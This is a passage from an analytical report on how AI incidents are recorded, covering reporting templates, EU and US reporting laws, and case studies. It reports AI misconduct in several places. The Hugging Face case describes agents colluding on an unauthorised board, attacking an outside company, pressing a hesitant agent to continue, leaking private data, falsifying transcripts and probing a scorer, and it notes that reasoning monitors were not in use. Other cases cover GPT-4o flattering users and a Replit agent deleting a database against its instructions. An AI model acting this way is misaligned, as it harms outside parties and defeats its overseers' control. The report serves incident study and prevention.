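Sidhu and colleagues built their template after comparing frameworks from the European Commission, the OECD and CSET. A reporter first states whether the report is initial, follow-up or final. The authority assigns the initial report an ID, which later reports reuse. A clinic could therefore report an overdose this week and add the summariser in a follow-up next month, after working out what happened.

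The reporter then gives a start date, a detection date and an end date, and marks each as known, estimated or unknown. The end date is when the systems returned to normal functioning. In a separate box, the reporter should describe what the system did or failed to do, including only observable behaviour and no causal explanations. For the clinic, that would be "the assistant recommended 1,540 mg for a patient who should have received 700 mg".

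Next comes a block for implicated systems. The reporter fills in a new copy of it for each system whose behaviour may have contributed. Each block has room for:

- the system's role, either "main contributing system" or "other contributing system";
- the model's name, version, release date, type and architecture;
- its intended use, from a list such as medical diagnosis or content moderation, and its actual use at the time;
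- its configuration, including how autonomous it was and which external tools it used;
- known limitations and safety measures;
- known interactions with other AI or non-AI systems that were relevant to the incident, in free text.

The last section of the form covers causes, after one on who was harmed and how badly. The reporter describes the suspected contributing factors in words and ticks any that apply from a list: data, model, system, deployment context, user behaviour, organisational context, gaps in governance, external factors or unknown.

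This suits the overdose case far better than a record with a single "system" field, because the clinic could complete separate blocks for the store, the summariser and the dosing model, each with its own version. If the clinic also gave release dates for the versions in use, a reader could see that two of the three had changed shortly before the overdoses began, which few other forms would show.

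Some components don't fit the form well. The name and version fields are for a *model*, and both are marked with an asterisk, which normally means a field is compulsory. But a store that looks up a patient's weight may not contain a model. The clinic could enter the store's name anyway, or mention the store only under interactions with other systems. Two clinics reporting the same kind of overdose could choose differently, so one report would list three systems and the other would list two.

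The roles are also hard to assign. The overdose needed both changes, so neither the store nor the summariser was obviously the "main" system. A reporter might choose the dosing model because it produced the wrong number, although it was the only one of the three that had not changed. The roles also don't distinguish changes that were both necessary from changes that were each sufficient, which need different repairs, as the previous section explained. The reporter can explain this in the box for contributing factors, but the list of factors to tick has "system issue" and no option for an interaction.

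Sidhu and colleagues offer the template as a starting point, and they list as an open question how reports can capture the contributions of several interacting systems. Under their separate monitoring guidelines, companies would keep inputs, outputs, model versions, configuration settings and dated records of changes to tools and safety layers. A company that did so would probably have much of what it needed to describe the links between components, but to fill in the template it would have to condense that material into a paragraph.

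### What free text loses

Suppose three hospitals use this template to report the same kind of overdose. Under interactions, the first writes, "The summariser removed the unit before passing the weight to the dosing model." The second writes, "The model received malformed input from preprocessing." The third writes, "Integrated with a third-party records store." All three statements are true, but a search for "summariser" or "unit" finds only the first. Only someone who already suspected a common fault would connect the three reports, and even they would have to ask the third hospital what its records store had sent.

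With a fixed row for each link, the reporters would have to name the sender, the receiver, what passed and how it changed. For example:

| From | To | What passed | Change on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | Summariser | Patient's weight | None; value in pounds |
| Summariser | Dosing model | Patient's weight | Unit removed |

A researcher could then search for every incident in which a component removed a unit. The second hospital would notice that "preprocessing" isn't a component, and the third that it had left most of the row empty. Some hospitals still wouldn't know the answers, but their blank cells would show which information was missing.

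An empty free-text box may mean that no other system was involved, that the reporter didn't know whether one was, or that the reporter ran out of time. In the template, reporters mark dates and numbers of people affected as known, estimated or unknown, but the box for interactions has no such choice.

The number of boxes is also a problem. Each system's block has one box for its interactions. Three systems therefore have three boxes for six possible directed links, since each can send data to the other two. The link from the summariser to the model might appear in either system's box, in both with different wording, or in neither. An analyst who counts links has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same one.

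The wording of AIID reports can vary a lot even when they describe the same event. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested software that matches new reports to existing incidents, a job that editors do by hand. One of their examples is an accident at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where a machine punctured a can of bear repellent. In the extracts they print, one report describes "an automated machine" and another "a robot". One headline reports that 54 workers were treated, and the other that 24 were sent to hospital.

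On a collection of 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, Russo and colleagues found that models trained to compare the meaning of texts were better at matching reports of the same incident than methods that look for shared words. Adding the full description to the title improved the ranking scores by about 15 to 25 percentage points. Software can therefore use free text to recover some of the information lost to inconsistent wording. But it is easier to match two accounts of one warehouse accident, which share a place, a company and a can of bear repellent, than to find two different accidents with the same faulty connection. Two overdoses in different hospitals, for example, might share only a missing unit that neither reporter mentioned.

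Software could also turn the text into structured fields afterwards. Bieringer and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT on AIID's material. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of tags that annotators have in common divided by the number of different tags they used. Three human annotators averaged 0.71, roughly five shared tags out of seven. Agreement between ChatGPT and the humans was around 0.55, and the team recommended using language models only to support human annotators. Newer models may well do better, but they would have the same difficulty with the third hospital, whose text contains no fault to extract.

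Free text is useful because a reporter can describe a kind of interaction that nobody foresaw, and because fixed categories go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of techniques from before the transformer era would now put most incidents under "other". They propose making reports available in machine-readable form so that others can add finer labels later. Since every link will still have a sender and a receiver as components change, a reasonable compromise would be to use fixed fields only for those two and the order, and free text for what went wrong.

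### Legal duties to report

Reporting laws cover a narrow set of events, and most of their rules on a report's contents concern the product or the model. Companies that report under these laws have access to logs, so official forms could ask for more detail than public databases do.

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems have to report serious incidents to the authorities. High-risk systems include some that operate critical infrastructure. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, an incident is serious if the system's failure directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

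- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider has 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days otherwise. The word "indirectly" matters for the clinic because a nurse or a pharmacy tool may come between the assistant's number and the patient. So the law can cover a failure between components if the system is high-risk and the harm is serious.

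The European Commission published draft guidance and a draft reporting template for Article 73 in September 2025. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's approach identifies a product by its EU database number, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions. This suits a medical device sold as a single packaged product. The dosing assistant might have an entry in the database, but the store and the summariser, which other companies run as online services, might have none.

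The form has two open questions about causes, "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" The Commission expects a definite root cause only in the final report, which is sensible because a provider with two days to report is unlikely to have heard back from all its suppliers. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. For example, "summariser error" would count as an answer to the question about the likely cause.

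Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed its rules for those systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most providers will probably have nothing to report under Article 73 until those duties apply.

General-purpose models come under a different part of the Act, and postponing the high-risk rules doesn't remove their providers' duties. Bieringer and colleagues cite Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply, this information includes the chain of events that led to the incident and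 a root cause analysis. Bieringer and colleagues also mention the affected models and fail-safe measures.

A chain of events, which most of the schemas in the table lack, could describe exactly what happened between a store, a summariser and a model. But the provider of the general-purpose model has to write it, and that provider may have no contract with the clinic and may never have heard of the summariser. The provider might see only a chain that begins when a request containing the number 154 arrives and ends when the model returns a dose. Everything that explains the overdose happened earlier, beyond what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon.

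California's SB 53 also concerns model developers. Those with the most capable models, called frontier models, report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours in urgent cases. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of event that count as a "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
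- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the one case, described earlier, that doesn't require harm.

None of these fits the overdose. The clinic isn't a frontier developer, nobody stole any weights, and the model did what the clinic wanted with the number it had. A failure between components could qualify if it were severe enough, for example if a faulty connection between an agent and its monitoring led to a loss of control and a death. But the law classifies events by what happened to or through a frontier model, so it doesn't cover ordinary failures in applications.

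New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same definition as California. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In practice, this leaves two of the four duties for an incident in December 2026: California's for frontier developers and the EU's for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Both fall on companies that make models. Companies that combine models, data stores and filters into a product are the most likely to know how the parts connect, but under these four laws they will mostly have no duty to report until the EU's high-risk rules apply. Other laws, such as those on medical devices or data protection, may require some of them to report.

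### Forms and filled-in records

Reading the forms doesn't show what people write in them. A diligent reporter could describe an entire cascade, with times and versions, in the one box that Sidhu and colleagues provide for interactions, and a careless reporter could ignore a whole page of fields for links. The forms limit what is easy to record and compare, but information they don't ask for isn't necessarily lost.

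Tests of the forms are small. Bieringer and colleagues applied their scheme to 16 incidents and revised it, and then three of them tagged five more to measure agreement. Those three had helped to design the scheme, so people who hadn't might agree less often. The largest disagreements were about harm, where two of the three had less experience. Because the scheme excludes systems with several components, the test couldn't show whether people would describe a link between components in the same way.

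Some early readers also found the scheme bureaucratic, because it has fields for information that the reporter may not know or that a company may not want to share. That objection would be stronger against a form that added a row for every link.

AIID has a field for implicated systems, but it may be incomplete in older entries. New records should list these systems when the evidence supports it, but Atherton and McGregor don't require editors to research the systems in an old incident whenever they edit it for another reason. They recommend filling in missing systems when the evidence is already clear, when the edit concerns the systems, or as part of a planned audit. This is a sensible use of a small staff's time, but it means that a researcher who finds only one system listed in an entry from 2021 can't tell whether only one was involved or whether nobody has gone back to check.

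## What developers' and investigators' case reports show

For a few incidents, a company with access to the logs has published a post-mortem, its own account of what happened and why. Comparing that account with a short record of the same incident shows what the record leaves out. Five cases are detailed enough for this: an outage at Cloudflare, a drop in the quality of Anthropic's Claude models, an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok, and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. AIID and the OECD monitor have entries on Grok and Hugging Face. For the other three, this section uses a hypothetical record that names one model and one harm.

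### Cloudflare: a database change that stopped websites

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers web pages for other companies and shields their sites from attacks. On 18 November 2025 much of its traffic stopped, and people who visited its customers' sites saw error pages. In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) described this chain of events:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that its users could see details of some additional tables.
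2. One program regularly asked the database for a list of columns without specifying which part of the database it meant. It now received duplicates.
3. The program used the list to build a "feature file" for a machine-learning model that judges whether a visitor is a person or a bot. (A feature is one trait that the model takes into account.) The file normally held about 60 features and now held more than 200.
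4. The file went out to every machine in the network.
5. The software that routes traffic had room for 200 features. It crashed when it read the larger file.
6. Other Cloudflare services depended on the routing software and failed too. Most customers couldn't log in to their dashboards, because the login page used one of those services.

The order of events is clear, although the figures don't quite agree. Cloudflare also writes that the file doubled in size, and twice 60 is only 120.

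Deciding which component failed first is harder. The database returned accurate information, but the program that queried it relied on an old assumption about what the answer would contain. The limit of 200 was more than three times what the model normally needed, but the routing software could not safely handle a file that exceeded it. Cloudflare describes no fault in the bot-detection model itself.

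Cloudflare was also moving its customers from an old version of the routing software to a new one, and the same file affected the two versions differently. On the new version, visitors got error pages. The old version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people. Sites without such a rule were unaffected. A customer on the old version would probably have reported that the bot detector was inaccurate, and the people maintaining an incident database could easily have filed that as a separate incident with a different cause.

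Even Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. The program rebuilt the file every five minutes, and initially only part of the database had the new permissions. Good and bad files therefore alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing. The engineers' suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which ran on someone else's infrastructure, went down by coincidence. They began investigating at 11:32 and were confident by 13:37 that the file was the trigger. Most traffic was flowing again at 14:30.

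A record that read "bot-detection model, outage" would identify roughly the right part of Cloudflare, which is about as much as outsiders could establish. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, found in its *Cloudflare outage analysis* (2025) that the errors occurred when the bot-management feature evaluated requests. It summarised Cloudflare's own finding as "a component-level failure in bot management service". An engineer who had only that summary would check the bot-management code and might never look at the database query. Cloudflare's repairs addressed the connection between the query and the code, in part by checking the company's own configuration files as strictly as files from users.

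An editor could reasonably treat this as an ordinary computer outage and leave it out of an AI incident database, even though the file existed only because a machine-learning model needed it.

### Anthropic: three faults that looked like one decline

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs its models, as it explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

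One was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread the load across servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their next message was likely to go there too, so some people got a long run of bad answers while others got none.

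On 25 August a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips began to corrupt some output. Users who asked a question in English occasionally got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

The remaining fault dated back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software for TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) as a model was writing. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they repaired what they thought was the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. Without the workaround, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results. The bug had done little harm until then, and removing the workaround would have been safe if the bug had not existed.

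The three faults overlapped across models:

| Fault | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | From 5 August | – | – | – |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | 25 to 28 August | – | – |
| Compiler bug | Suspected, but engineers couldn't reproduce it | – | Confirmed | Suspected from user reports |

If incidents were recorded by model, each record would match a column of this table, but the faults the engineers had to repair are in the rows. An entry for "Sonnet 4, degraded quality" would combine at least two unrelated faults, and the compiler bug would appear under two or three model names with nothing to connect the entries.

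Anthropic's public status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), mostly recorded which models were affected and when. The 9 September version, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*, listed one issue that had affected Sonnet 4 and another that had affected Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests, with dates for each. It described the causes as "a bug" and "a separate bug". Three days later Anthropic added Opus 3 to the second issue. Customers could use the notice to check whether a bad answer fell within the affected dates, but another company that had made a similar change to its own token-selection code would have learned nothing from it.

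The diagnosis took weeks for several reasons. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to any single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the routine change Anthropic had made that day.

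Poor answers alone may not count as harm under AIID's or the OECD's definition, so this case may not be an AI incident. It is better evidence of how hard such faults are to diagnose than of what incident databases miss.

### OpenAI: changes that looked good separately

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

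OpenAI often separately tests many small changes to a model's training, then combines them in one model and tests that. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change "had looked beneficial individually", but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

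In this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model learns to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The main signal has a weight of 0.8 and users' ratings have a weight of 0.2. Two changes to the training each shift 0.1 of the weight from the main signal to users' ratings.

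| Weight of main signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (before the changes) | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.7 (either change alone) | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.6 (both changes) | 6.8 | 7.2 |

With either change alone, training still favours the candid answer. With both, it favours flattery.

OpenAI did test the combination before launch. It ran its usual evaluations on the finished model and tried it on a small number of users, and the results looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. Testing the whole system didn't help much because the problem was sycophancy, and none of the launch tests measured it.

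The evidence for an interaction is also weaker than in the Anthropic case. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and doesn't report training versions of the model with only some of the changes. Testing every combination of the three changes would be expensive, since it would take eight versions, including one with none and one with all. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the user ratings alone caused most of the sycophancy. OpenAI came closer to that account in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April 2025), where it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

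A record that named one model would describe this incident fairly well, because a particular version of GPT-4o misbehaved and restoring the previous version solved the problem. But the record would omit why that version misbehaved, which another developer would want to know before adding users' ratings to its own training. A trace, the machine-made log of the steps a system took to handle one request, wouldn't contain the reason either, because the changes had combined during training. A full record of data flow and control flow in the running product would therefore need a history of the model's training alongside it.

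ChatGPT's behaviour still depended partly on the system around the model. Late on 27 April, before withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce much of the harm. If a record gave the model's version but not the system prompt, readers could not tell conversations before that change from those after it.

### Grok: several explanations for one day of posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Three public explanations followed within days, each about a different part of the system.

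- **Users' prompts.** On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.
- **The system prompt.** Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI had added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. She thought that Grok's training and the material it collects had probably contributed too.
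- **Code outside the model.** xAI later blamed an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it called independent of the underlying language model. The update was active for 16 hours, according to the statement in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

All three could be partly right. In a New York Times report attached to AIID's entry, xAI said Grok had relied too heavily on X users' posts after the code update. If so, the code may have passed extremist posts to a model whose instructions made it readier to repeat them. xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the language model is plausible if it means the model hadn't changed. But the model still wrote Grok's posts, and a different model might have refused. xAI could run the same requests with and without the code update to measure how much each part contributed. Outsiders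 can't, because they don't have the old code or the requests.

The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1146*, lists "Grok" and "X (Twitter)" as the implicated systems and has 34 reports attached. Its description covers the posts, X's deletion of some of them and xAI's announcement of new content filters, but doesn't mention the code update. Under the MIT labels, the main cause is "AI".

The list rightly includes X, but it doesn't distinguish between X's two roles in the incident, which were supplying the posts that Grok read and displaying Grok's replies. If xAI's explanation is correct, an engineer needs to know about the supply of posts. The OECD's entry, *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025), has more detail on harm, with labels for psychological, reputational and public-interest harm and for harm to human rights. For the technology,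 it gives the tasks "content generation" and "chatbots".

AIID's editors had good reason not to endorse xAI's explanation, but they could have attributed it to the company in a few words, such as "xAI later blamed an update to code outside the model". Readers would then know that the cause was in dispute and which parts of the system to ask about.

### Hugging Face: hundreds of agents and several models

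In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. During these tests, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, which ran on several models and were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

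The agents divided up the work. One acted as a coordinator and, while active, gave out roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. The investigators found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with the coordinator.

Agents also changed each other's decisions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after reasoning that it shouldn't harm outside systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as permission and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop a transfer of private data. Someone who examined only the hesitant agent would find that it had dropped its objection, but the reason was in the other agent's message.

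The test contributed to the incident. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents also believed the automated scorer would check how they had found an answer, but OpenAI's version didn't. The agents had read a public description of the test that didn't match OpenAI's version. Wijk and colleagues think the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

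A comparison that OpenAI made afterwards is the best evidence against blaming the model alone. OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during this test and found that adding ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had also not applied its monitors of the models' reasoning to these tests, and it estimates that they would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

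OpenAI attributes most of the activity to one internal research model, although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private data into a public dataset. Unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and OpenAI has since quarantined that model's weights. A record that named only the internal model would therefore identify an important part of the cause.

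Public descriptions of who carried out the attack vary widely. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had at first blamed unknown agents. The OECD monitor has two entries, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) and *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026). AIID lists the attack as *Incident 1604*.

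| Source | Who or what carried out the attack |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's first statement, according to Fortune | Unknown autonomous AI agents |
| OECD, entry on a multi-day breach | "An autonomous AI agent" |
| OECD, entry on "Skynet Day" | "A rogue OpenAI system" |
| AI Incident Database | OpenAI models, with eight implicated systems in a list |
| OpenAI | Mainly agents running on one internal model, with some on GPT-5.6 Sol |
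| Wijk and colleagues | About 700 agents, out of about 1,200 on the message board |

A researcher counting incidents with the OECD monitor could count this one twice, because the monitor has two entries for it. One dates the attack to 11 to 13 July and the other to 22 July, the day after OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were responsible.

AIID's entry is much better than a record that lists a single model. The editor's notes include a timeline and mention that the agents coordinated with one another. But the entry's list of eight implicated systems mixes the test, the victim's infrastructure, GPT-5.6 Sol and "large language models" without showing that the test set the tasks, that the infrastructure was the target, or that GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part than the internal model. The 12 reports attached to the entry don't include the investigation by Wijk and colleagues.

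At first, the evidence was split between Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes reconstructing the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, but the company didn't know whose agents were involved. OpenAI had the agents' messages but didn't connect them with Hugging Face until 20 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Information was also scattered within OpenAI. One team had seen activity on an earlier message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know the board existed.

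Even complete logs would have left some questions open, because the logs themselves may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined, though only on a small scale. Anyone who fills in an incident record from logs therefore needs to know whether the system could alter them.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since listed basic facts that investigators of such incidents should establish, including which models took part, under what conditions, with which safeguards, and whether different instances colluded. An incident record with one field for the model would cover part of the first of these facts.

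### How companies choose what to publish

Companies decide which failures get a detailed account. Anthropic writes that it doesn't usually share so much about its infrastructure and did so this time because of the "scope and complexity" of the problems. If other companies decide the same way, complicated failures will be overrepresented among published post-mortems, because a fault in one component that is fixed within an hour is unlikely to get a long public article.

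But some complicated failures may never get a post-mortem. Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI ran most of the components involved in their own failures, so their engineers could inspect them. When the components come from several suppliers, as in the clinic's overdose, no single company could write a full account. Nobody knows how large either effect is, or whether they roughly cancel out.

Companies also choose how to describe the cause. xAI was about to release a new model when Grok made its antisemitic posts, so it had a commercial reason to blame code outside the model. Anthropic used its post-mortem to deny that it lowers the quality of its models when demand is high. Convenience doesn't make either explanation false, but Anthropic's is easier to believe because it gives dates, error rates and code that other engineers can examine, while xAI gave much less detail.

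Outside investigators only partly solve this problem. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack is 37 pages long and the outside investigators' report is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI set the investigators' questions and the period they could cover. It excluded the earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove any non-public information. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the report. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, though they say these tools are often unreliable.

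The explanations also changed over time. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack for the first few hours. OpenAI first gave one cause of sycophancy, then several three days later. Anthropic published its post-mortem 43 days after the routing error began, and the full reports on Hugging Face came out 44 days after the attack ended. Both delays were far longer than the OECD monitor's four-day limit for adding articles. Updating the original account helps readers find the later explanation. OpenAI (2026) did this with its first statement on Hugging Face, adding notes on 29 July and 26 August, the second with its findings.

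Together, the five cases are good evidence that failures between components happen in widely used products, and that a record of one model can leave out what engineers need to repair the failure. The facts that explained these failures were often ordinary, such as which server answered a request or when somebody changed a database permission. But five cases chosen because someone had explained them in detail can't show how common such failures are. To estimate that, researchers would have to start with incidents collected without regard to their cause and work out how many involved more than one component.

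## How often failures cross components: counts from incident collections

No published collection quite meets that standard. But several teams have collected hundreds or thousands of AI failures and sorted them by cause, and three collections provide figures that resemble a share of failures involving more than one component: roughly 13%, 34% and 37%. The teams included different kinds of failure and defined their categories differently, so an average of the three would be meaningless.

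### 150 failures in systems with several AI components

The 34% figure comes from Paul and Nandy's *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026). They classified 150 incident reports, of which 97 came from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, which developers use to connect models to documents and tools. The other 53 came from unnamed companies.

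Paul and Nandy included an incident only if it involved a system with at least two interacting AI or machine-learning components, had a documented root cause, and either affected users or triggered an alert to an on-call engineer. They excluded failures with outside causes, such as a cloud provider's outage, unless the system's own design had made them worse.

Two researchers read each report independently. They noted the boundary between components where the failure began, the path it took, the root cause, and how and when people detected it. They then grouped their notes into 23 failure types. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling differences. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.)

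| Where the failure began | Incidents | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | Outdated or mismatched search index (16) |
| Generation of text | 31 | Invented answers based on irrelevant documents (12) |
| Tools | 29 | A slow outside service that holds up everything else (10) |
| Orchestration, which decides what runs when | 28 | Endless retries (9) |
| Integration, or passing data between parts | 24 | Values that change type on the way (8) |

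Across these categories, 34% of incidents showed what Paul and Nandy call cascade amplification, in which one component's failure grew as it passed through later ones. In 51%, the system kept producing wrong output while every health check passed, which they call silent degradation. People took 4.2 days on average to detect silent failures, about 500 times as long as the 12 minutes they took to detect crashes. A few very long cases could account for much of the 4.2-day average (one failure after a re-indexing job lasted nine days), and the paper gives no median.

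The 34% applies only to systems with more than one AI component, because the selection rule excluded all others. If half of all AI failures happened in single-component systems, the same incidents would make up 17% of the total. The category also requires one component to fail first, so it would probably miss an accident like the Mars Polar Lander's, in which every part met its requirements. But Paul and Nandy assign all 150 incidents to a boundary between components, so under a looser definition, all of them could count as crossing components.

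The patterns also overlap less than their definitions suggest. Paul and Nandy count a third pattern in 22% of incidents, where the output has a valid format but the wrong meaning and health checks don't detect the error. By that description, nearly all of these incidents should also count as silent degradation. Yet only 11% of incidents show two or more of the three patterns, so the coders can't have classed more than half of the 22% as silent degradation. The coders must have drawn a distinction that the paper doesn't explain. The kappa of 0.84 appears to cover the 23 types, so it is weak evidence that the patterns were coded consistently.

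One of the paper's examples can't be right as told. Paul and Nandy report that a Python program sent a confidence threshold of 0.85 to a TypeScript program and got back 0.85000000000000001, which failed a strict equality test and caused the system to drop 23% of its results. But both languages normally store such numbers in 64-bit double precision, where representable values near 0.85 are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. The two numbers differ by only 10⁻¹⁷ and round to the same stored value, so the test would have treated them as equal.

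Something similar could have happened if one component stored the number in 32-bit single precision, which turns 0.85 into roughly 0.85000002. The incident may therefore be real but its explanation garbled. The paper doesn't identify the original report, so readers can't check. Garbled explanations could also affect the totals, because the coders relied on root causes recorded by other people.

Paul and Nandy also tested safeguards in a six-component system they built. They introduced one fault for each of the 23 types and ran each scenario 100 times with and without each safeguard. Circuit breakers, which cut off a component after repeated errors, reduced the average number of components a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Content checks between components caught 73% of silent failures, and strict rules about data types prevented 92% of integration failures. Systems with three or more safeguards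 recovered 71% faster than systems with only basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy warn that this baseline is weak, because production teams often also use standard retries, and that they tested only one design, outside live production. The experiment suggests that the boundaries between components are a good place for safeguards, but it can't measure how often boundaries fail, since the researchers put the faults there themselves.

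### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection specific to AI agents, with 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record needs a retrieved source and a word-for-word quotation from it. The team set aside another 52 leads that lacked such a source.

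The registry leaves out deepfakes, audits of bias in a model's output, and classifiers that only decide who is eligible for something. For the events it does admit, the schema asks for more about the mechanism than most of the schemas compared earlier:

- how the event became public;
- whether a real party suffered harm, or someone only demonstrated that harm was possible;
- whether the agent acted, a person acted on its output, or the AI was the target;
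- how independently the agent acted;
- which kinds of system were involved, from a list of 12 that includes coding agents, memory stores and multi-agent systems;
- what started the event, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a document;
- which safeguards were present, and whether they held;
- what the consequences were.

One record in the registry concerns a coding agent on the platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Kumar and colleagues code this as realised harm by a semi-autonomous agent. Another record concerns a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. They code it as demonstrated because researchers showed that the attack worked, but nobody documented harm to a customer.

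The part of the schema that Kumar and colleagues call the event pathway records what started the event, who acted and what followed. It has no field for what one component passed to another in between. A record can list several kinds of system, but the list is unordered, as it is in AIID.

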